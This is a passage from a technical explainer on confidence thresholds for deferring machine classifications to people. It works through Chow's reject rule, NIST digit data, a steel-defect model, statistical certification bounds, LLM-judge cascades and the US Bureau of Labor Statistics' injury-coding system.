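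In the 1970 paper Chow showed that the error rate can be worked out from the deferral rate alone, if one knows the deferral rate at every threshold up to t. Suppose a machine reads 10,000 characters and would defer 600 of them with t at 0.10, 1,000 at 0.05 and 2,000 at 0.01. The 400 characters between the first two thresholds have chances of error between 0.05 and 0.10. At an average of about 0.075, they contain 30 errors. The next 1,000, at about 0.03, contain another 30, and the last 8,000, at about 0.005, contain 40. With t at 0.10, then, the machine gets roughly 100 of its 9,400 kept characters wrong. Smaller steps make the figure more exact, and in the limit the sum becomes an integral,

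E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s),

where E(t) is the share of all characters that the machine keeps and gets wrong, and R(s) is the deferral rate at threshold s. The minus sign is there because R falls as the threshold rises.

This is attractive because nobody has to check any characters. But the calculation adds up the machine's own estimates, so it is only as accurate as they are. For the overconfident model B in the urgent-letters example, the same sum predicts 16 errors, but the model made 65.

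A cruder limit helps with planning. The deferral rate can't be higher than the machine's error rate without deferral, divided by t, because every deferred character has at least a probability t of being misread. Hellman and Raviv derive this limit in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970), though their t is the minimum top-class probability, which is 1 − t here. If a machine misreads 2% of characters and an error costs as much as ten hand readings, t is 0.1 and people will have to read at most 20% of the characters, probably far fewer.

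### Hand-printed digits at NIST

In *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, Garris and Wilson (1992) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured such a curve by running a neural network on 2,100 handwritten forms, each with 130 digits. The network had ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and answered with the digit whose output was largest. If that output fell below a threshold, the system marked the digit for a person to key in.

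The first two columns below are NIST's measurements, and the others are calculated from them. The fourth column compares each deferral rate with the rate two percentage points lower, and the last assumes that an error costs as much as ten hand readings.

| Deferral rate | Accuracy on kept digits | Errors per 1,000 digits | Errors avoided per extra deferral | Cost per 1,000 digits, in hand readings |
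|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 59.3 | – | 593 |
| 2% | 95.2% | 46.6 | 0.63 | 486 |
| 8% | 97.4% | 23.9 | 0.27 | 319 |
| 10% | 97.8% | 19.8 | 0.21 | 298 |
| 14% | 98.3% | 14.5 | 0.11 | 285 |
| 16% | 98.5% | 12.9 | 0.08 | 289 |
| 20% | 98.7% | 10.5 | 0.05 | 305 |
| 40% | 99.1% | 5.3 | 0.02 | 453 |

Nearly two thirds of the first digits sent to a person were errors. By the time 14% of the digits had been sent, only about one in nine of those being added was an error. By 16%, that rate had fallen below one in ten, which is t, and the total cost is lowest at that point. If an error cost as much as twenty hand readings instead of ten, the office would stop at about 20%.

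Garris and Wilson call the gain in accuracy beyond 20% deferral negligible, but whether it is depends on how serious an error is. At 50% deferral, the system still avoided about one error for every 90 extra deferrals, so an office willing to do 100 hand readings to avoid one error would have reason to defer more.

The size of the winning output isn't necessarily a calibrated probability, but the office doesn't have to treat it as one if it reads the stopping point from a table like this. It raises its threshold until the measured yield falls to t, whatever the threshold's value. This requires a set of digits with known answers, which NIST had.

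No threshold eliminated every error. Even with 98% of the digits deferred, about 0.4% of the remaining ones were wrong. This may be partly because the system first had to cut each line of handwriting into single digits and sometimes did it badly, for example by splitting a 4 into two pieces or leaving a 5 and a 6 joined. The network still assigned a digit to every image it received, and in one of the report's examples it classified a joined 5 and 6 as a 7.

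Garris and Wilson also trained a second network to decide which digits to defer. It took all ten outputs of the first network as input, and they expected it to do better than a threshold on the largest output alone. It did equally well up to a deferral rate of about 15% and slightly worse above that, even though its 15,000 training examples came from the same forms as the test. They attribute this to the first network's outputs being so close to 0 or 1 that the nine lower ones add almost no information about whether the answer is right. They suggest that a better second network would need the original image features as input. The threshold also requires only one comparison per digit.

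### What the rule takes for granted

Chow's proof assumes that the machine has the true probabilities. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, concedes that this may never be the case in practice, but defends the exact solutions as a guide to design. When p is estimated, it must be well calibrated as well as rank predictions well, because the rule compares the machine's chance of error with a fixed probability, t.

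Chow also treated every kind of error as equally serious, so reading a 3 as an 8 counts the same as reading an 8 as a 3. When one error is more serious than the other, the band is no longer centred on 0.5, as in the river temperature case.

This calculation also assumes that every deferral has the same cost, D, and produces a correct answer. But real transcribers make mistakes, and Garris and Wilson point out that even people cannot read some handwriting. If a person misreads 5% of the deferred characters, the average cost of a deferral is D plus 5% of the cost of an error, and the machine should defer only when its chance of error exceeds t + 0.05. With t at 0.1, θ falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The 5% would have to be measured on the characters that people receive, which are the hard ones. A fixed cost also assumes that someone is always free to read one more character.

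Finally, the two costs have to be comparable. Franc and colleagues note that this is difficult when errors and deferrals are measured in different physical units. It is easy to say that an error is as bad as ten hand readings if the error is a wrong digit that a clerk will later have to correct. Stating a ratio is much harder when a deferral takes minutes of a doctor's time and an error harms a patient. An organisation may then find it easier to fix a deferral rate or a maximum error. That choice still implies a value of t, which the organisation can read off the curve.

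### A threshold for each class

In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Fumera, Roli and Giacinto set out to relax the first assumption. Like the forecasting model in the Oxford section, a machine may be better calibrated for one answer than for another. Suppose that at a top-class probability of 0.90, its predictions of 3 are right 95% of the time but its predictions of 8 only 80%. With t at 0.1, it should keep the 3s and defer the 8s, but a single threshold can't separate them because their top-class probability is the same.

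Like *RadAnnotate*, they use a separate threshold for each predicted class, higher where the classifier's confidence is too high and lower where it is too low. They report a proof that, at any deferral rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold. This follows almost immediately, since setting all the thresholds equal gives Chow's rule. The practical questions are how much accuracy improves and whether one can find the right thresholds from limited data.

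To find the thresholds, Fumera and colleagues start with values so low that the machine defers nothing. At each step, they try raising each threshold by various small amounts and make the change that adds the most accuracy per extra deferral. They stop when no change improves accuracy within the permitted deferral rate, though this procedure can miss the best combination of thresholds.

The researchers tested separate thresholds for each class on remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England, where two classifiers sorted pixels into five classes such as sugar beet, potatoes and bare soil. For the first classifier, which labels a pixel according to the most similar known pixels, class thresholds were more accurate than a single threshold at every deferral rate up to 20%. The second, a neural network, gave similar results. But the researchers chose the thresholds on the same 5,820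 pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in those pixels more closely than one can, so the comparison favours their method, and the gain on new images would probably be smaller.

With two classes, setting a separate threshold for each has the same effect as recalibrating p and then applying Chow's symmetric band, provided the recalibration keeps the cases in order. Both methods put a lower and an upper cutoff on the original p. Separate thresholds are less demanding because they have to be right only at those two cutoffs, while recalibration is meant to correct the whole scale. Separate thresholds can't fix a bad ordering of cases within a class.

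Two cutoffs are also enough for an organisation that wants to limit each kind of error separately. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proves this with an argument much like the swap above. The proof starts with any rule that meets both limits, then moves its positive answers to the cases with the highest p and its negative answers to those with the lowest. Coverage stays the same, and neither error rate among the kept cases goes up.

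## A factory inspection model: what a confidence threshold promises

Chow derived the threshold from the cost of an error. A team can also pick a round number that sounds strict, as two computer engineers at İstanbul Arel University did in *RobustDefect-LLM*. Their system sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect, and a fixed rule assigns an action to each kind. The factory accepts steel with scratches, which are minor, reworks steel with inclusions, pitted surfaces or crazing, and rejects steel with either of the other two defects. The system acts alone only if its top-class probability is at least 0.90, which would be a θ of 0.8 with two classes. Otherwise a person decides.

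The rule also requires the top class to lead the runner-up by at least 0.10. This requirement sent no extra images to people in the study's test, and it never can. If one class has a probability of 0.90 or more, the other five share at most 0.10, so the lead is at least 0.80.

### 237 reviews for two errors

The model classified 268 of 270 test images correctly. The last column below, which is not from the study, gives the number of errors we would expect if the probabilities were calibrated.

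| Top-class probability | Images | Average probability | Errors made | Errors expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 0.51 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0.80 | 0 | 44.8 |
| 0.90 or more | 33 | 0.93 | 0 | 2.3 |

The threshold sent the first two groups to people, 237 images or 87.8% of the total. Both errors were among them, so review efficiency was 0.8%. Reviewers would have checked about 118 correct answers for every wrong one.

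The model was badly underconfident. Its average top-class probability was 0.80, so a calibrated model would be expected to make 54 errors, but this one made 2. One possible reason is that the researchers saved the version of the network that was most accurate on a separate set of validation images. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so choosing a version this way doesn't favour calibrated probabilities.

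The model ranked its predictions by certainty much better than it estimated their probability of being correct. Both errors were among the 14 least certain images, so a cutoff of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 reviews instead of 237.

Even the two errors would have done little harm. In one, the model mistook a scratch for an inclusion, which would have sent acceptable steel to rework. In the other, it mistook an inclusion for a pitted surface, but both defects go to rework. The 237 reviews would therefore have prevented one wrong action in total.

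With an overconfident model, the same threshold fails in the opposite direction. For model B in the urgent-letters example, it would defer nothing. The workload and the error can't be determined from the 0.90 threshold alone, so both have to be checked on data. Unlabelled images are enough to check the workload, but checking the error takes labelled ones, usually more than people expect.

### What 33 correct answers prove

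The system kept 33 images and got all of them right. If the true error among kept cases is r and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. A 5% error rate would produce 33 correct answers about 18% of the time, so the result hardly counts against it. The largest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance exactly 5%:

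r = 1 − 0.05^(1/33) ≈ 0.087.

The true error could therefore be as high as about 8.7%. The study gives a 95% interval for accuracy of 89.43% to 100%, which allows an error of up to 10.6%. This figure is higher because a two-sided interval splits the 5% chance of being wrong between its two ends, leaving only 2.5% for underestimating the error. A factory that only wants to know how high the error could be can use the one-sided bound of 8.7%.

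The same formula gives the number of kept cases, all of them correct, that it takes to certify a given error at 95% confidence.

| Error to certify | Kept cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To show with 95% confidence that the model is wrong on less than 1% of the cases it keeps, the factory must check about 300 of those cases and find no mistakes. For other error rates, the number is roughly 3 divided by the rate. If the check finds mistakes, the 1% limit requires a larger sample, with 473 cases for one mistake and 628 for two.

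Only kept images count towards certification, so a stricter threshold requires more labelled images. At 12.2% coverage, the factory would need about 2,450 labelled images to get 299 kept ones, but the whole dataset has 1,799. The test supports a stronger claim about the model without deferral. Two errors in 270 images give an upper bound of 2.3% on the error rate, compared with 8.7% for the 33 kept images. The kept images are probably easier than the rest, but there are too few of them to show it.

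These bounds also assume that each image is independent evidence. Several photographs of one steel strip may all be easy to classify for the same reason, and the researchers could not reconstruct which images came from the same production run. If some did, the 33 correct answers are even weaker evidence than the bounds suggest.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A factory can turn this calculation round and use it to choose the threshold:

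1. Fix a target error, and a small probability δ of missing it that the factory can live with.
2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the data.
3. Take labelled cases that played no part in training. For each threshold, count the kept cases and the errors among them, and compute the upper bound.
4. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target.

If a threshold keeps n cases and k of them are wrong, the bound b is the solution of

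Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. It applies to kept cases because, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves, the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution once the number kept is known. That holds for a threshold fixed in advance and for independent cases from one source.

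Trying several thresholds weakens the guarantee. With δ at 0.05, each threshold that misses the target has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, and with twenty candidates, the chance that at least one passes this way can be much higher. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With twenty candidates, this raises the number of error-free cases needed to certify a 1% error rate from 299 to 597. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans its thresholds without any correction and accordingly claims no guarantee.

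This way of setting thresholds for neural networks goes back to Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They sort the labelled cases by confidence and first test a threshold in the middle. If its bound is below the target, they try a lower threshold, which keeps more cases, and otherwise a higher one. Halving the range each time takes only 13 tests for 5,000 cases, so they divide δ by 13 instead of by thousands. Their proof sketch has a gap because it treats the 13 thresholds as fixed, when each one after the first depends on earlier results from the same cases. Fixing the whole list beforehand, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention*, avoids the problem.

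Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ at 0.001 and tested the method on standard image collections. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a target error of 1% gave 78.6% coverage, and the error on new images was 0.92%. On CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes and a much weaker model, a target of 2% gave only 21% coverage. The measured error stayed below the target every time.

The paper's bounds look too low, however. In the 1% case, the model made about 31 errors on 3,911 kept calibration images, and the paper gives a bound of 0.99%. The formula above gives about 1.3% for a single test at δ = 0.001, and about 1.5% after dividing δ by 13. The results on new images are still good, but the paper's figures don't support a guarantee at 99.9%.

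### Testing thresholds in order

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a different correction, which tests each threshold at the full δ. It starts with the strictest threshold, moves down one step at a time, and stops at the first one that fails. This procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes by luck, which has a probability of at most δ.

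The order in which thresholds are tested can keep a good option from being certified. Suppose the factory wants an error of at most 5%, at 95% confidence, and uses the 270 test images as its calibration data. If it starts at 0.90, where the bound is 8.7%, the first test fails and the search ends with nothing certified. Letting the model decide every image would have passed, with a bound of 2.3%. The list should therefore start at a threshold that leaves the model enough cases to pass the test, here at least 59. The factory could also divide δ among three options fixed in advance, such as 0.90, 0.60 and no deferral. The bound for no deferral would then be 2.8%, still within the target. On this evidence, a factory that accepts a 5% error rate needs no reviewers, provided its own images resemble the test images.

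Jung and colleagues applied their method to language models that judge writing. The model reads two texts and predicts which one most human annotators preferred. The usual confidence scores were far too high for this task, so the researchers showed the model a few past choices by each of several annotators, asked it to predict each annotator's choice, and averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4 on one set of chat answers, this cut the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

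The system starts with Mistral-7B, a small, cheap model. If a model's confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to the next model, first GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. Each model's threshold is set on the calibration cases that the cheaper models deferred, and δ is split equally among the three models.

For summaries of online posts, the target was 90% agreement, with δ set to 0.1. The researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time with a different random set of 500 calibration cases.

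| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.90 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold with an observed error under 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models, tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The second row uses the model's confidence as reported, with the same 0.90 threshold as the factory. That threshold keeps 90% of the cases here, compared with 12% in the factory, and it misses the target more often than not. The third row uses calibration data but has no margin for chance variation, so it meets the target about half the time. Adding the margin reduced coverage very little, although the last row also benefits from having three models.

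The savings depend on the target level of agreement and the number of simulated annotators. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. With a target of 80% and one simulated annotator per judgement, the three-model system judged 77.6% of cases and agreed with people on 80.2% of those, for about a fifth of the cost. With a target of 85% and five simulated annotators, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once.

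The cases without a verdict were also harder for people. In a follow-up with three to five annotators per case, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on these cases, compared with 90.2% on the others. A single reviewer therefore wouldn't reliably settle a case without a verdict.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control methods give a weaker guarantee, that the error stays within the target on average over all the calibration sets an organisation might have drawn. If half of those sets led to a threshold with 3% error and half to one with 7%, the average would meet a 5% target. But an organisation usually calibrates once, and it may get the 7%. The binomial method limits how often calibration produces a threshold whose error exceeds the target. However, the average guarantee assumes less, only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable,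 meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

The original form of conformal risk control doesn't work for the error among kept cases. It needs a loss that can only fall as the threshold rises, and deferring a case the model got right makes the error among the rest go up. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gets round this by measuring stability, that is, how many places the threshold moves along the sorted cases when one calibration case is removed. The guarantee then holds with an allowance of

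2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where α is the target error, n the number of calibration cases and E[K] the average of the largest such move. With a 5% target, 1,000 cases and an average of five places, the allowance is about 0.95 percentage points. It is a share of all cases, so as a share of the kept ones it has to be divided by the coverage, a step missing from the paper's final formula. At 50% coverage, the guaranteed error is then about 6.9%, not 5.95%. A model that ranks its errors well should have a small E[K], because its error rate crosses the target quickly and in one place.

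*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) offers both kinds of guarantee. One version recalculates the threshold for every new case, and its guarantee holds on average if the cases are exchangeable. The other sets its thresholds once, and its guarantee holds with a chosen probability if the cases are independent and come from one source. Both versions output a set of possible classes for each kept case, and the guarantee applies to the whole set, not to any single class in it. On CIFAR-10, with 70% coverage and a 10% target, the sets contained about 2.5 classes on average. For a yes-or-no question, a set containing both answers doesn't settle it, so someone would still have to review the case.

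Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, also assume only exchangeability. They use the calibration data to compute a score for each new case, such that the score times the unknown loss averages at most 1. The system accepts a prediction when its score is high, because a high score is evidence that the loss is small. The loss can be any bounded number, so the method also suits organisations for which some errors are worse than others.

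A threshold can meet any of these error targets and still send nearly everything to people, as the factory's did. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) certify a minimum coverage along with the maximum error, and a lower limit on the net benefit after counting a cost for each deferral. Their method requires independent cases and separate data for training, for choosing the candidates and for the final test. The candidates must be fixed before that test. If none meets both the error and coverage limits, the method reports that the task is infeasible, which is more useful to a manager planning staff than a threshold that sends people more cases than they can review.

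These guarantees hold even when the confidence score is poor, but coverage falls. In *COVER*, with a target error of 5%, ranking sleep recordings by top-class probability gave 31.5% coverage. A score trained to predict the model's errors raised coverage to 48.8%, and adjusting that score to maximise coverage within the target raised it to 50.4%. The study chose its thresholds by observed error, without a guarantee.

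All of the guarantees also depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases, a condition discussed in the river temperature example. Mild artificial blur, noise and changes in brightness lowered the steel model's accuracy from 99% to 88%, and stronger ones lowered it to below 40%.

### Why each class needs its own guarantee

The error rate over all kept cases can be much lower than the error rate in a rare class. Suppose a model keeps 1,000 cases, 50 of them positive, and labels them all negative. Its error rate is 5%, so it meets a 5% target while missing every positive. The Oxford spinal reports had about the same proportion of positives.

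*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) sets a separate error limit for each class and defers as few cases as possible while meeting both limits. The method learns one region of cases that could be positive and another of cases that could be negative, each large enough to contain nearly all of its class. Cases in the overlap go to a person. Without deferral, lowering the error rate for one class eventually raises it for the other, so it may be impossible to meet both limits.

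The limits apply to all the cases in a class, including the deferred ones, which count as neither right nor wrong. A 1% limit on misses therefore means the system wrongly dismisses at most 1% of all positives. Kalan and colleagues prove that a learned rule can overshoot each limit by an amount roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples in that class. Having more negatives doesn't make the limit on misses any more reliable.

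Under the binomial bound, an organisation needs 299 positive cases with no misses to certify a miss rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence. If 5% of its cases are positive, it has to label about 6,000 to find them. The factory has six classes and kept 33 images. If these are spread evenly, each class has five or six, and six correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of 39% at the same confidence level.

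## Injury reports at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics: a threshold set against human accuracy

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measured the accuracy of its staff as well as its model, and looked for the threshold at which the two together produce the best results. A limit on a model's errors doesn't show whether people would do better on the same cases.

The Bureau's Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII) asks employers to describe injuries in a few short answers. It collected about 300,000 descriptions a year in the 2010s, and Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, gives a more recent figure of over 200,000. A typical description is of a sanitation worker who slipped while mopping a gym floor and fractured an arm. The Bureau codes the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury (a fracture), the part of the body (the arm), the event (a fall), the source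 (the floor) and any secondary source. It can then count, for example, how many janitors had falls that year.

According to the Bureau's *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, only people assigned these codes before survey year 2014. Measure (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence in Data Processing*, estimated that coding took about five minutes per case and more than 20,000 hours a year in total, which is full-time work for ten people. The coders chose among 840 codes for occupation, 440 for the event and 1,400 for the source.

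### One probability for each code

The model gives every possible code a probability, and these add up to 1. In Measure's simplified example with three codes, the job title "assistant mechanic" gets probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, so the model picks the third code. The Bureau then compares 0.70 with its threshold to decide whether to defer the code.

Distance from 0.5 doesn't work as a measure of confidence with 840 codes, because the most likely code may have a probability of only 0.30. That is as far from 0.5 as 0.70 is, so the two-class formula would give both a relative confidence of 0.4, even though the code at 0.30 is far more likely to be wrong. Ranking by top-class probability puts them in the right order, and with two classes it gives the same queue as distance from 0.5.

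The system decides separately for each code whether to defer to a person. For the worker in the gym, the model might have very high confidence in "arm" but low confidence in whether a "sanitation worker" is a janitor or a refuse collector. A person then assigns the occupation code and the model assigns the rest.

### A thousand cases coded by experts

The Bureau first compared the model's codes with those its staff had already assigned. In the 2013 test, the model matched the existing occupation code 80% of the time, while people who recoded the same cases matched it 66% of the time. This comparison may favor the model, because it learned from codes that the same workforce had assigned and may have learned their mistakes too.

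The Bureau therefore built a better standard, described in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017). It drew 1,000 random cases from 2011, hid their codes and sent each case to three experts in different regions. The experts coded the cases without discussing them, and specialists in the national office settled disagreements. The Bureau then scored three sets of codes against this standard.

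| Code | People | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | – | 85.0% |

The human-assigned codes date from 2011 and had been through automatic consistency checks and state and national review, so their accuracy reflects the whole process rather than the work of a single coder. The Bureau first used logistic regression, a simpler model than the neural network. The neural network made 39% fewer errors than the manual process, averaged over the six codes.

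Many of the human errors were in the finer detail of the codes. The first two digits of a code give its broad category, and at that level people coded the event correctly 82.1% of the time. They were also more accurate than logistic regression on event and source, by less than two percentage points. An organisation that cares mainly about broad categories could therefore choose a different threshold for deferral.

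On average, two experts gave the same code only 70.4% of the time. Some narratives have no obvious correct code. For instance, the occupation system has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics, but an employer may write "firefighter/paramedic".

This agreement rate also limits how accurate each expert could have been. If two experts are each right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right about 70% of the time. But experts probably find the same cases hard and sometimes make the same mistake, which would raise their agreement. Their individual accuracy was therefore probably below 84%, which means each expert assigned the wrong code at least about one time in six.

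If people had assigned every occupation code instead of the Bureau's neural network, accuracy on this sample would have fallen from 78.6% to 68.3%. Treating the person as always right would therefore be a serious mistake here, because it implies that deferral never does harm and that the safest policy is to defer everything.

### Scoring the mixture

In slides from 2019, Measure describes how the Bureau looks for a threshold:

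1. Take a candidate threshold between 0 and 100%.
2. Use the model's code wherever its probability is above the threshold, and the human code everywhere else.
3. Score the resulting mixture against the experts' codes.
4. Repeat for the other candidates and choose the threshold with the best overall quality.

The sample already had a human code for every case, so the Bureau could test any number of thresholds without more human coding.

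This small example uses 1,000 occupation codes. Its totals match the accuracies in the slides, 74.3% for the model and 68.3% for people, but the split into bands is invented.

| Top-class probability | Codes | Model right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 400 | 384 | 324 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 250 | 202 | 178 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 150 | 92 | 84 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 120 | 48 | 59 |
| Below 0.30 | 80 | 17 | 38 |

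People are also less accurate on the codes that are hard for the model, but their accuracy falls more slowly than the model's. They become more accurate than the model when its confidence drops below around 0.50. The next table gives the combined score of model and human coding at each threshold.

| Threshold | Codes assigned by people | Right, from the model | Right, from people | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
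| 0 | 0 | 743 | 0 | 743 |
| 0.30 | 80 | 726 | 38 | 764 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 678 | 97 | 775 |
| 0.70 | 350 | 586 | 181 | 767 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 384 | 359 | 743 |
| No automatic codes | 1,000 | 0 | 683 | 683 |

The best threshold is 0.50. At this threshold, people assign 200 codes and get fewer than half of them right, but the model would have got only 65 right. At a threshold of 0.90, people assign 600 codes, yet the total number of correct codes is no higher than with the model alone. If people were always right, this threshold would produce 984 correct codes.

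The search is based only on accuracy and leaves out staff time. Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.50 sends 120 more codes to people and produces 11 more correct ones. In Chow's terms, this is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth at least 11 hand codings. An agency short of coders might reasonably stop at 0.30.

A sample of 1,000 is also rather small for choosing a threshold. The thresholds of 0.50 and 0.70 differ by only eight correct codes, which could easily be due to chance, and the selected threshold's score will be slightly too high because the same cases were used to choose it. The result is a best estimate and does not have the statistical guarantee discussed in the factory example.

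The human accuracy figure in the calculation may also be out of date, because it comes from 2011, when staff coded everything. In Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019), Measure said that automation gave staff more time to contact companies and review codes. If people now do better on the hard cases, the best threshold is higher than the one calculated from the 2011 sample. Kaplan says in *Note to Reviewer* that the Bureau has also considered showing coders the model's suggestions. That could make coders more accurate or lead them to repeat the model's errors, and the 2011 codes can't show which.

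### Ten years of deferral rates

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives the share of each code that the model assigned. The last column below, calculated from the others, is the deferral rate averaged over the six codes. A code that the Bureau had not yet automated counts as fully deferred.

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Source | Secondary source | Event | Average deferral rate |
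|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| 2015 | 60% | 42% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 25% | 0% | 14% | 58% |
| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% | 0% | 46% | 49% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 74% | 0% | 59% | 32% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 91% | 73% | 15% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 73% | 66% | 34% |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 94% | 93% | 95% | 9% |
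| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 93% | 8% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 81% | 19% |

(Measure's 2017 paper has the 2015 figures for nature and part the other way round.)

When the model deferred 8% of codes, people had to read more than 8% of the narratives. In 2022, the six deferral rates add up to 48%. If no narrative had more than one deferred code, the model fully coded only 52% of them. If the deferred codes overlapped as much as possible, it fully coded 83%. The true figure lies between these two, and it matters for staffing because a person has to read the narrative to assign even one code.

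The Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) states that staff "subsequently validated" the 2022 automatic codes, but does not specify whether they checked every one.

The average deferral rate more than doubled in 2020 and again in 2023. At 200,000 narratives with six codes each, the 2020 increase would raise the number of codes people assign from about 180,000 to about 400,000. No explanation from the Bureau was found for either change, in its table or elsewhere, but there are some good candidates.

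In 2020 the Bureau's classification had no code for Covid-19, so the Bureau put most cases under "other diseases due to viruses, not elsewhere classified". According to the Bureau's *How COVID-19 is reflected in the SOII data*, this category had an estimated 390,020 cases in private industry that year, about a third of all cases involving time off work. The previous published figure, for 2015, was 20, so a model trained on earlier years had almost no similar examples to learn from.

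That accounts for the nature code more easily than for occupation, which fell from 90% to 65% even though catching Covid doesn't change a worker's occupation. The Bureau may have had people assign every code in Covid cases, which would lower all the shares at once, but then it is odd that the share for event fell by only seven points.

A heavily revised injury classification took effect in 2023, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*. The share of codes assigned automatically fell that year for all five codes that use the classification, with nature dropping from 95% to 72%. The share for occupation, which uses a separate system, rose from 83% to 89%. Measure had warned in 2017 that new classifications might force a return to manual coding until there was enough new training data, but the model still assigned most of the codes. He had also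 suggested that a neural network could carry over much of what it had learned to a new set of codes, which may partly explain this result.

Figures from before and after 2021 should be compared with care. Oh reports that the Bureau switched that year to a new kind of model, a transformer built on an existing language model, which may explain much of the recovery. The cases changed too, because under a plan in the Bureau's *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (2021), the survey began to collect details of injuries that led only to a job transfer or restricted work, in all industries. A falling deferral rate could reflect a better model, easier cases or a lower threshold, and readers can't tell from the table how much each contributed.

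The published figures end with 2023. The Department of Labor's current inventory still lists the system as deployed, with staff free to "focus on complex or uncertain cases".

### Moving slowly and holding back a sample

In 2012, the Bureau first used the model only to review codes assigned by people. It let the model assign some occupation codes in 2014, then added nature and part of body in 2015, source and event in 2016, and secondary source in 2019. The model was least accurate on event and source codes, which the Bureau added late.

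The Bureau automated more slowly than the accuracy figures required. Measure had already found, in *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives*, that the model was comparable to trained coders or better, so the Bureau could probably have automated far more in 2014 without losing accuracy, but it started with about a quarter of one code. This choice reflected its risk appetite, though nobody wrote that as a number. The Bureau accepted more human errors, of a kind it knew well, to limit the damage from machine errors it had not yet seen.

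Measure's other precaution is to hold back a sample of cases and keep reassessing the model on them. Deferral alone can't replace this check, because it shows people only the cases with low probabilities. If the model gives a wrong code a probability of 0.97, the code goes through without review. In 2013 Measure also proposed reviewing codes to which the model gives a low probability, but that would miss this error for the same reason.

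Such errors can arise when the classification changes. The model's probabilities add up to 1 over the codes it was trained on, so if the right code is new, the model can't choose it and may assign nearly all the probability to a similar old code. No threshold would reliably catch this, but having people code a random sample of the kept cases without seeing the model's answers would.

The people who check the sample also have to be accurate enough. In the highest band of the worked example, the model is wrong on 4% of codes and people on 19%. If one coder checks 1,000 of these codes and makes errors independently of the model, the two will disagree on about 220, but the model will be wrong on only about 40. Counting every disagreement as a model error would make the model's error rate look more than five times as high as it is, and the Bureau might raise its threshold and lose accuracy. This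 is a good reason to use several experts and settle their disagreements, as the Bureau did for its original sample, at least for the codes where the coder and the model differ.

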